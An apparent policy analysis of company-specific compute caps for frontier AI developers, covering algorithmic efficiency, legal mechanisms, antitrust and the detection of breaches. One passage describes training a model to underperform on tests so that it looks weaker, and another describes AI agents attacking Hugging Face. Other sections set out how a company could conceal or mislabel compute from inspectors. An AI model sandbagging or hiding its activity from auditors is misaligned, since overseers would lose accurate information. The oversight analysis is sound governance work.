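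Like a bank near failure, an AI company may accept almost any fine if it expects one more training run to give it a decisive lead, or expects to go bankrupt without that run.

Kupiec and O'Brien also point out that if regulators limit risk in only one category, such as trading, banks can move it into another, such as loans. An AI company with a limit on training could likewise shift its effort to inference.

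Parkinson's compromise looks more useful for compute than the original idea. He would let banks choose their own figure above a minimum, and put any bank that exceeded its figure back under the standard rule, on stricter terms, for an extended period. For an AI company, the regulator could set a ceiling and let the company name any lower number in return for lighter auditing. A company that exceeded its own number would lose that choice and be subject to a stricter formula. The ceiling would be the main limit on compute, while the company's number would give the regulator early warning of its plans.

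### How better algorithms loosen a fixed cap

Suppose a company has a cap of 300,000 H100-equivalents. Counting in this unit already adjusts for faster chips, but it doesn't adjust for better algorithms and training data, which let a company train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Researchers account for this with effective compute:

effective compute = compute × gain in efficiency

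If efficiency triples every year, the same 300,000 H100-equivalents can do the work of 900,000 after one year and 2.7 million after two, so a company can increase its effective compute ninefold without exceeding its cap.

Three is reasonable for an example, but the true rate could be much higher. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about 3× a year from the falling cost of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 study that put the gain at 2× to 6×. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched older ones with less training compute. It found yearly reductions of 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×, but warned that the method was quite unreliable.

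Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this research and gives a best guess of 10× a year for all training, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. This is probably the best current estimate. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its figure by tracking the least training compute that any model has needed to reach a given level of capability.

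| Efficiency gain per year | Source | Growth in effective cap after two years | Cap that would cancel the growth, starting from 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end for Bengio and colleagues and Epoch AI | 4× | 75,000 |
| 3× | *The Price of Progress* | 9× | 33,000 |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 100× | 3,000 |
| 60× | MIRI | 3,600× | 83 |

A cap may loosen more slowly than the higher figures imply, because some of the measured progress comes from distillation, which lets a developer match an existing model with less compute. A capped company at the frontier may have no stronger model to distill.

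Some algorithms also help much more at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer with the older LSTM design and tested other changes to training. For small models trained with around 10^15 FLOP, all the tested improvements together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 8. Earlier work had estimated a 22,000-fold reduction from a decade of progress at the frontier. The experiments suggest that much of the gap comes from a few innovations that become more valuable as compute grows, above all the switch to transformers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the apparent progress would have been far smaller if compute had stayed fixed, as it would under a cap.

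It is unclear how much weight to put on this. Epoch AI notes that the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP and the frontier results extrapolate from them by a factor of 100,000. It also thinks better data explains a lot of recent progress, since models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. A cap would also push companies to economise on compute. Bornstein and Bedi argue that US chip restrictions did this in China, where DeepSeek found ways to approach frontier performance at a fraction of the usual cost.

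### Rules for adjusting the number

The simplest response is a fixed schedule. A regulator that believed algorithmic efficiency triples every year could use the grandfathering formula with γ at one-third, cutting each cap by two-thirds annually. If efficiency actually doubled each year, the company's effective compute would shrink by a third annually. If it grew 10× a year, effective compute would more than triple annually. A fixed schedule is predictable, but the evidence isn't good enough to choose the rate.

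The cuts would also be very costly if they applied to a company's whole fleet, because it would have to switch off chips it had already paid for. A cap on capability research is easier to tighten because the company can still earn money from the chips it moves out of research. Lowering the allowance from 50,000 H100-equivalents to 17,000, for example, frees 33,000 to serve customers. This is a strong practical argument for capping research compute and not total compute.

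Some proposals leave the adjustment of limits to judgement. Keep the Future Human proposes limits that are "adjustable as appropriate" and acknowledges that better algorithms may require lowering them, or may make compute a poor quantity to limit.

AI Futures Project would measure capability and adjust the shares to match. The measure could be something like the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test results into one score, preferably with some private tests that companies can't prepare for. If models improved faster than intended, the regulator would raise the minimums for customers and safety research. The regulator wouldn't have to estimate algorithmic progress, because it would respond to the resulting capabilities. Auditors would have to test models that a company uses only internally, or the score would lag behind the most important models.

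A company would then have a reason to make its models look weaker, for example by training a model to do badly on tests of AI research. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving the model some extra training on those tasks, which should bring out the hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs that it had trained the model to do badly.

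Companies could also agree in advance on what happens at a given score. In the LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) suggests that the share of compute devoted to safety should reach 25 percent at 205 points and keep rising with capability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169, according to the post. ptd bases the choice of 205 on a loose comparison with nuclear safety and admits that the demand is too weak. The trigger is the useful part, and companies might accept it more readily while it is still some way off.

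Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, would limit the models themselves. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he proposed in November that developers agree not to cross common limits until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. The limits would use "perplexity and other measurements". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and better models score lower. A more efficient algorithm would bring a company to such a limit sooner but would not raise it, which largely avoids the problem of effective compute. Perplexity alone would miss gains from letting a model reason for longer, so the other measurements are important. Pachocki has not yet said what they are, where the first limit should be or when it would start.

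## Making a cap legally binding on one company

A cap binds a company only if someone else can enforce it and the company can't rewrite it alone. The best form for a compute cap is probably an order from a regulator with legal power over the company. The US Federal Reserve used such an order to limit the size of the bank Wells Fargo for more than seven years. No US agency clearly has the same power over AI developers, so a comparable order would probably need a new law.

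The main legal forms run from weakest to strongest:

| Legal form | Real case | Who can enforce it | Who can loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | OpenAI's 2023 promise of compute for safety research | Hardly anyone | The company |
| Law that enforces a company's own framework | California's SB 53 | California's attorney general | The company, by publishing a new framework |
| Negotiated undertaking | OpenAI's 2025 terms with Delaware and California | The two attorneys general | The company and the attorneys general together |
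| Supervisory order | The cap on Wells Fargo's assets | The Fed | The Fed |
| Licence condition | The November 2026 rule on renting chips | The US Commerce Department | The Commerce Department |

### Promises to the public

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it would use 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" for this work over four years.

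Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that the team never got close to that amount. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. These sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, also wrote publicly that it had struggled for compute. Tech Brew, citing the New Yorker, put the team's actual share at around 1 to 2 percent. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

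Even a court would have had trouble enforcing the promise, because nobody had said how to calculate the 20 percent. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or very little until the fourth. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, the team would have had 20,000 chips each year under the first reading and 5,000 under the second. Under the third, OpenAI could have provided 1,000 chips for three years and still claimed to be on schedule. OpenAI also said in the announcement that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted safety work done elsewhere in the company.

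Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, implied that the company would stop developing and releasing models if it couldn't keep their risks acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped this implied commitment in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that its capability tests often gave ambiguous results, that governments had moved slowly, and that it might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), adds that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It lists safety measures for the whole industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

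Anthropic's earlier promise was weaker than it looked because, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability level without equivalent safeguards. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company wouldn't keep, but they think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

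The policy still contains some conditional promises. If Anthropic has a model that could dramatically accelerate top-level research, and all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match their efforts or delay its own work until it can. A company could word a compute cap the same way, promising to stay under 300,000 H100-equivalents as long as its rivals do. But Anthropic has to judge for itself what its competitors are doing, and it admits that it will often lack the information to do so. Its board can also change the policy. A regulator that collected the same figures from every company would provide the missing information, and it could prevent the board from changing the commitment by holding the commitment itself.

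### A law that enforces a company's own framework

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, makes some of these promises enforceable. It covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Some duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year (Mayer Brown, 2025). A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risk (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties from a developer that breaks its framework (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *AI at the Frontier*, 2025).

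Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, wrote into its framework that it would use at most 300,000 H100-equivalents for capability research. Exceeding that number would then break California law. But the law doesn't require Alder to include a number, and each extra promise gives the attorney general another possible reason to sue. Alder could also raise its limit to 600,000, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

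Companies have some choice over which of their promises the law covers. Anthropic addresses its legal duties in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaking the policy wouldn't necessarily violate SB 53.

The law's reporting duties may be more useful for a cap. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says large developers must send a state agency their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The law also bars them from making materially false statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Legislators could add research compute to these risk reports without creating a new filing system.

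### Terms accepted in exchange for approval

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in October 2025 it reorganised its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, oversee charitable assets and could have sued to block the change. They let it proceed after OpenAI accepted conditions.

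Under the terms Delaware's attorney general announced, the OpenAI nonprofit keeps control of the company and appoints its directors. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's safety committee can require extra safeguards or halt a model's release. OpenAI must also give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

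None of these terms limits compute, but a government could ask for a cap in the same way when a company needs its approval for a merger or a large data centre. A negotiated deal is quicker than a new statute and can be tailored to one company, but it only works if the company wants something from the government. Anthropic and Google weren't asking for approval to restructure, so the two states couldn't demand the same terms from them. The states also lost most of their bargaining power once OpenAI's restructuring went through, and they left much of the day-to-day oversight to a committee of OpenAI's own nonprofit.

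In November 2026 California sued OpenAI's nonprofit and its company over the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. A public pledge can therefore have legal consequences if it deceives people. California also wants court orders to stop the alleged practices. A settlement could include a compute limit that the court would enforce, though there is no sign that California has asked for one.

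### The Fed's cap on Wells Fargo

In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from holding more total assets than it had at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. According to the Fed's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), the bank had pursued growth without controlling its risks, and customers had suffered widespread abuses. Wells Fargo could still take deposits and make loans. Every director had to sign the order, and the bank was to replace four of them by the end of the year.

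Wells Fargo's assets were easy to measure because large US banks already report their total assets to the Fed every quarter. Business Standard's *Yellen's blow to Wells Fargo* reports that the Fed would judge compliance by the bank's average assets over two quarters. Averaging is sensible for a bank, which can't fully control how much its customers deposit in a given week. It would work badly for a cap on chips, because a company could stay below the cap for part of the period and then exceed it for a burst of research.

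The Fed's order to Wells Fargo set conditions for ending the cap but no expiry date. The bank had 60 days to send the Fed its plans for better oversight and risk management (Wells Fargo, 2018). After the Fed approved the plans, outside reviewers would check that the bank had adopted them. Retail Banker International reported that a satisfactory review would end the cap, while a second review and other parts of the order would continue.

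Wells Fargo took much longer to satisfy the Fed than it expected. Its chief executive first hoped to do so by September 2018. According to American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?*, the bank later moved its estimate to early 2019 and then to some time after 2019. The Fed lifted the cap in June 2025, after an outside review and its own checks (Wilson, 2025), and ended the rest of the order in March 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

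Wells Fargo had a reason to fix its problems because its cap would end only when it met set conditions. A compute order would also need a schedule for reviewing its limit, because algorithmic progress of 3× a year would make a fixed cap about 2,200 times looser after seven years.

The Fed did change how it counted Wells Fargo's assets in an emergency. In April 2020, Congress wanted banks to lend quickly to small businesses during the pandemic, but the cap limited Wells Fargo's lending. The Federal Reserve's *Amendment of Consent Order* (2020) let the bank leave loans from the government's Paycheck Protection Program out of its total. In return, the bank had to give the processing fees from those loans to the US Treasury or an approved nonprofit within 45 days of the end of each quarter.

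The same approach might work for compute. If a regulator wanted a capped company to help defend hospitals against cyberattacks, it could exclude the chips used for that work from the cap and require the company to provide the service at cost. The exclusion would have to be narrow and easy to check, like the one for loans made under a single named programme.

The cap held down the bank's size. Wells Fargo ended 2018 with $1.895 trillion in assets, $56 billion or 3 percent less than a year earlier, according to *Fed shackles weigh on Wells Fargo*. A bank that can't grow has an incentive to swap safe assets for riskier ones that earn more. Wells Fargo doesn't seem to have done this in the first year, since its risk-weighted assets, which count riskier loans more heavily, also fell by 3 percent. The scandal may also have driven customers away, and these figures don't separate its effects from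 the cap's.

Imposing a similar order on an AI company would be hard because the Fed had powers and leverage that no AI regulator has. Federal banking law lets the Fed order a bank to stop unsafe practices, and banks need its cooperation for much of what they do. Wells Fargo agreed to the 2018 order, and it waived a hearing and judicial review when it accepted the 2020 amendment. An AI company would have less reason to give up those rights. The Fed was also responding to documented misconduct, whereas a cap meant to slow automated research would have to bind companies that have done nothing wrong. Such a cap would need a statute allowing the regulator to act before any harm occurs.

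### Licences and the limits attached to them

Under a licensing rule, an activity is illegal until the government permits it, which gives the regulator more control than an order does. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips works this way. It aims to stop companies from China and certain other countries renting chips abroad that they couldn't buy. It applies to suppliers who know that a data centre will give such a company more than 12 million TPP.

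This line is a threshold for needing a licence, not a cap. When a licence is needed, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides case by case, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, notes that the rule lists no factors for the decision. BIS could set a cap by approving an application only up to a stated quantity. It already applies a numerical condition to exports of H200 chips to China. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, an exporter must show that the combined total processing performance (TPP) of the chips it sends will not exceed 50 percent of the TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States.

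The rule makes suppliers do most of the checking. They have to keep records of how the data centre screens its customers, including who owns those customers. If the data centre won't provide the information, Katten explains, the law presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the problem first. This is a useful model for a cap because a regulator may struggle to see what a developer does with rented chips, but it can require cloud companies to find out how the chips will be used before renting them out.

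The rule also covers later changes of use. If a data centre bought its chips to serve Malaysian banks and then rents more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese developer, it needs permission at that point. Data centres that were already doing this must get a licence within 90 days, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The rule adds sites together only if they are linked, meaning that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A company that rented 11 million TPP from each of ten unlinked data centres would have 110 million TPP, or about 7,000 H100s, apparently without exceeding the threshold at any of them. Unlinked sites are poorly suited to training one huge model but adequate for thousands of small experiments. A firm-specific cap would therefore have to count all the compute a company rents, whether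 or not the sites are linked.

The exemption for recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that users see, shows how hard it is to define a permitted use. It applies only if the customer uses the compute exclusively for ranking and suggesting, and the supplier must file details with BIS. Systems that generate text, images or software don't qualify. DayOne runs the two largest of the data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor that ChinaTalk links to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk notes that DayOne gets 69 percent of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. Read generously, the exemption could therefore cover a large share of the compute the rule is supposed to restrict. Katten found that the rule's introduction contradicts the exemption by stating that data centres running recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a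 licence.

The rule's legal basis may also be weak. BIS said in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over the internet wasn't subject to export rules, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) infers that BIS thought it needed the legislation. A company challenging the rule could cite both facts in court.

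The US government can use export law to single out one company. In June, Commerce required a licence for Anthropic's newest models. According to National Law Review, BIS can also require a licence for particular chips by notifying a party to the transaction. But these powers concern exports and foreign users. On ChinaTalk's reading, the November rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, even when a Chinese company rents them. Limiting an American company's research within the country would almost certainly need a separate domestic licensing law.

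### The terms of a compute commitment

Whatever its legal form, a compute commitment needs at least nine terms before an outsider can monitor it.

| Term | What it has to settle | How a real rule or promise handled it |
|---|---|---|
| Parties and affiliates | Which subsidiaries, partners and contractors count | SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's |
| Quantity | The number and its unit | Wells Fargo had a limit in dollars of total assets |
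| Period | Whether the limit applies every hour, on average or in total | The Fed averaged two quarters |
| Measurement method | How to calculate the number | OpenAI's 20 percent pledge had no method |
| Reports | What the company sends, and how often | Some chip exporters must report TPP and quantities monthly |
| Access | Who can check the reports, and what they may see | Outside reviewers examined Wells Fargo's reforms |
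| Amendment | Who can change the terms, and how | The Fed and Wells Fargo signed the 2020 change |
| Expiry | A date or a condition that ends the limit | The Fed lifted the cap after a satisfactory review |
| Remedies | What happens after a breach | SB 53 allows civil penalties |

Without an agreed measurement method, a company and its regulator can reach very different totals. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, but no rule prescribes how to count them. Technius, which runs the video site Stripchat, reported about 31 million after removing 49 percent of its visitors on the grounds that they left after viewing one page. The European Commission thought the earlier steps in the count had already excluded such visitors. It put the total at about 62 million and imposed the duties in September 2023.

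The Commission and Technius were still in court three years later. The Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the court let the Commission reject the company's method as long as it gave sufficient reasons. By then Technius had revised its own user count to 37 million. With a disagreement of the same size about chips, a company could be at half its cap by one count and at the limit by the other. A training run takes only a few months, so it could finish well before such a dispute was settled.

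### A draft clause and its gaps

Suppose Alder and a regulator sign this invented clause:

> Alder will not use more than 300,000 H100-equivalents for AI research in any quarter. It will report its use to the regulator within 30 days of the end of each quarter.

It specifies a company, a number and a reporting duty, but Alder could comply and still do almost as much research as it liked.

- **Alder.** The clause doesn't mention subsidiaries. Alder could also pay an outside laboratory to run experiments and send back the results.
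- **In any quarter.** The number of chips in use changes from hour to hour, and the clause doesn't say whether 300,000 is a maximum or an average. If it is an average, Alder could use 900,000 for one month and none for the other two.
- **H100-equivalents.** Alder could choose whichever data-sheet speed makes its chips look slowest. The clause also gives no way to rate a chip that comes out next year.
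- **AI research.** Alder could label the generation of training data as customer service, or describe a capability experiment as safety work.
- **It will report.** The regulator has no right to see job logs or cloud contracts. The timing is bad too. A report can arrive four months after the first day of the quarter, and Alder's base model took only 90 days to train.

The clause also has no start or end date, no procedure for changing the number and no remedy. If it were an ordinary contract, a court would normally compensate the regulator for its losses, but a regulator loses no money when Alder runs extra experiments. US courts also generally refuse to enforce contract terms that punish a breach rather than reasonably estimate the loss. It is therefore better to put the commitment in a statute, or an order backed by one, than in a contract.

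A better version might read:

> From 1 January to 31 December 2027, Alder, the companies it controls and anyone doing AI research on its behalf will together use no more than 300,000 H100-equivalents at any time. All computing counts except the uses listed in Annex A. Annex B gives the rating of each chip, and Alder may not use an unlisted chip until the regulator has rated it. Alder will report hourly totals every week and give inspectors its job logs and cloud contracts on request. The regulator may change the limit only by publishing an order that gives its reasons, and Alder may appeal the order. If Alder exceeds the limit, it will stop all computing outside Annex A until inspectors confirm that it can comply, and will pay the penalty set by law.

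The most important change is that all computing counts unless Annex A excludes it. Alder now has to show that a job is customer service, instead of the regulator having to prove that it is research. The annex becomes the weak point, because Alder's lawyers would press for broad wording there, as with the recommender exemption. The clause also doesn't stop Alder from stockpiling chips during 2027 and starting a huge training run on 1 January 2028. Replacing the end date with release conditions would help, although Wells Fargo's experience suggests that Alder should then expect a long wait.

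### Antitrust law and the companies' rivals

A company takes on much greater antitrust risk by agreeing on a cap with its rivals than by accepting one from a regulator. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without considering whether it did any good. If Alder and a rival called Birch agreed to use at most 300,000 H100-equivalents each for research, customers could complain that the two had agreed to improve their products more slowly. A court might be more lenient about a limit on research than about one on sales, but the companies couldn't count on it.

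Safety is a poor defence for an agreement between competitors to limit competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful.

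In September 2026, chatbot subscribers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that public support for slowing AI development by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that the companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

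The suit looks weak if public statements are its only evidence. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an agreement, and similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough. Companies may also jointly ask the government for regulation, even if it would reduce competition, under the doctrine established in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). The *Pacing the Frontier* letter seems to be protected by this doctrine because it asked for government support. Private messages in which the companies agreed on limits would make the case much stronger.

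Caps set by a regulator avoid the problem if each company deals with the regulator separately. Alder could tell the regulator that it would accept a cap of 300,000 as long as Birch got the same limit, and Birch could say it would accept that cap if Alder did. The regulator could then bind both under a statute, and neither company would have promised the other anything. This would give cautious companies much of what Anthropic wants from its conditional promises, without anyone having to guess what competitors are doing.

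The protection could disappear if Alder and Birch chose the numbers together and then asked an official to approve them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that government officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to raise petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this was no defence, because Congress hadn't authorised the scheme. To protect the companies, a state must also clearly express its policy of restricting competition and actively supervise the companies that carry it out. A California agency that accepted the companies' numbers without checking them might therefore leave the companies open to lawsuits.

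Publishing reports creates a smaller risk. If each company announced how much research compute it would use next quarter, its rivals could adjust their own plans without meeting. A regulator could reduce this risk by keeping forecasts confidential and publishing the figures after the quarter ends.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers, whatever models they build. The trigger would be something like a company's total annual spending on AI research or compute. Financial services and insurance are already regulated in a similar way, because their risky products change faster than product-specific rules can.

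Like Caputo and Ansari, they argue that training compute is a poor and worsening guide to what a model can do, because extra inference also adds capability. Their example is o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 training operations in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that month.

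Model-level rules also raise questions that get harder as AI does more of the research. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what should happen if a regulated model discovers a more efficient design and the company uses that design to train a successor below the threshold. The law could cover the successor because a regulated model discovered its design, but it would then also need rules for later successors and for designs that people and AI systems found together. With a rule that covers the whole company, there is no need to trace where each design came from.

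Some risks don't belong to a particular model. A company might fail to protect a secret algorithm, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also want regulation to gather evidence before anyone knows exactly which properties make a model dangerous, which is easier when the law covers all of a company's activities. They count only five to ten US companies at the frontier.

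All this supports counting compute across a company, but not setting a separate cap for each company. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately do not specify what the rules should require, and their trigger would apply to every company that met it.

A spending trigger would miss a small company that distilled a dangerous model cheaply or downloaded one. It also wouldn't end the accounting disputes. If a cloud company rents chips at half the market price to a developer it has invested in, that developer could use twice as much compute as a rival paying the market price before reaching the trigger.

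The more serious worry is that officials could use rules about companies to punish companies they dislike. There are so few frontier developers that even a general rule can target just one. On Epoch AI's central estimates, a rule for companies using more than 1.7 million H100-equivalents would have covered only OpenAI at the end of 2025.

OpenAI has already raised this objection to California's lawsuit. Its spokesperson told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The obvious reply is that OpenAI's agents were the ones that attacked Hugging Face. But a regulator that set caps according to reported incidents would penalise companies for reporting them. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed only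 27. A company in that position would have even less reason to disclose the rest if each one could lower its cap.

US constitutional law probably offers only limited protection to a company singled out for a cap. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court let a homeowner sue for unequal treatment after her village demanded a 33-foot strip of land to connect her to the water supply, while asking others for 15 feet. But the government wins such cases if it has any rational reason for the difference, and a regulator could usually find one for an AI company. Congress can also sometimes name a company in a law. In 2018 a federal appeals court upheld a law that barred federal agencies from using software from the Russian company Kaspersky, because the court saw the law as a security measure and not a punishment.

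Fairness would therefore depend mostly on how legislators design the scheme. The Fed's growth limit on Wells Fargo was stricter than its penalties for similar practices at other bank holding companies, according to a statement quoted in Business Standard. But the Fed could point to a long record of misconduct, and an AI regulator setting preventive caps would have no such record for most companies. The regulator could instead apply one published formula to every frontier developer, give written reasons for any departure, and let the company challenge those reasons in court.

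## Detecting and punishing a breach

A company can break a compute cap by using chips it hasn't declared or by mislabelling what its declared chips are doing. If a company had many undeclared chips, existing records and inspections would probably reveal them. Mislabelled work is harder to detect, and finding it mostly requires auditors or informants inside the company. Most fines available today are far too small to deter a frontier developer. Enforcing a cap would therefore depend on the threat of stopping a company's research or cutting off its access to chips, and on a regulator willing to carry out that threat.

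### A false report

Alder, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, may use up to 300,000 H100-equivalents for AI research. Its report for the first quarter of 2027 omits 40,000 rented chips used for research and wrongly lists another 60,000 research chips under customer service.

| Use | Reported H100-equivalents | Actual H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | 280,000 | 380,000 |
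| Serving customers | 720,000 | 660,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,040,000 |

The regulator sees only the reported figures, which are comfortably under the cap.

### Where the missing chips would show up

The regulator can start by asking other companies for the same numbers. Cloud providers already record which chips each customer rents and for how long, because they bill for it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates these records as usable today. If Alder's providers reported directly to the regulator, their total would be 40,000 chips higher than Alder's. Renting 40,000 H100s for three months at $2.77 per chip-hour also costs about $243 million, which would be hard to keep out of audited accounts.

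Each provider sees only what its customers rent, and none sees the chips Alder owns. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, conclude that cloud companies could probably detect workloads that a developer has split up to avoid regulation. Ansari notes that detection is harder when the work is spread across providers that don't share information.

A chip register would also cover owned chips, listing each chip's serial number, owner and location from manufacture to destruction. Ansari thinks this needs engineering work but no new research. Software could also check a chip's location remotely. A trusted server would send the chip a coded request and time the response. No signal travels faster than light, so a response that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from less than 150 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network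 of several dozen such servers would cost under $1 million over several years.

Inspectors can visit sites to check whether the register is accurate. They can pick serial numbers from the register and ask to see the chips, or pick chips on the floor and look them up in the register. Only the second method would reveal undeclared chips. Inspectors could use both methods now, but visits take a lot of staff time and show little about what a chip was computing the week before.

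Power meters monitor sites between visits. At Epoch AI's figure of 1,450 watts per H100, the missing 40,000 chips would draw about 58 megawatts. An inspector would notice that much power at a site used only by Alder, but at a large cloud site with many customers, the meter wouldn't show whose chips were drawing it.

### Finding research labelled as customer service

None of these checks would flag the other 60,000 chips, because they exist, are where Alder reported them and draw the expected power. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists how compute is divided between training and inference among the things inspectors can verify now or soon. That looks optimistic if the company is trying to hide something.

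Detailed power readings may help. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes tests of a meter, placed outside the chips, that detects training by its regular rhythm. Within a day, it caught most training runs hidden in declared inference. The most successful method of concealment escaped detection for a day about one time in seven, but it needed 93 percent more compute for the same result. With that overhead, Alder's 60,000 mislabelled chips would do the work of about 31,000. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), however, found that power readings alone leave room for some undeclared work.

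A training detector also misses the research that Alder's AI agents do through inference.

Software that classifies jobs has similar limits. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but only on clouds whose users were cooperating. If 100 of Alder's 10,000 jobs were in breach, and the software classified 95 percent of both breaching and innocent jobs correctly, it would flag 95 breaches and 495 innocent jobs, so a flag would justify inspecting a job but wouldn't prove a breach.

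Someone then has to inspect the job. An auditor with the same access as an Alder engineer could read its code, see which team started it and find out where the results went. If the output of a "customer service" job went into Alder's next model, the job was mislabeled.

Bank regulators already station examiners inside the largest banks, though this doesn't always work. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, but it questioned the derivatives trades described earlier only when press reports prompted it to. AI auditing is much less mature. Ansari describes a four-level scale for AI audits. Its designers think the top level, which includes short-notice inspections and continuous monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

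Whistleblowers could report a breach that leaves no clear trace in the logs. California's SB 53 already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but enforcing a cap would require protection for anyone who reports a false compute figure. Rewards might also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million.

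### What the hardware can do

Chips could eventually do some of this checking themselves. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power, but its designers built them for debugging, not to resist tampering. Researchers have proposed adding a sealed processor that would count a chip's operations and produce records an outsider could trust. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such features, plus four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work had started in early 2026, enough chips would be in use some time between mid-2031 and early 2034.

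Equipment outside the chips could be ready sooner. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting devices, which are still at the design stage, on every data cable entering or leaving a data centre. They would record a short code calculated from the data, but not the data itself. An auditor could later demand the original data and check, in a protected facility, whether it produced the same code. Companies would otherwise keep their data secret.

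Ansari's paper sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness. Some appear more than once because they have easier and harder versions.

| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
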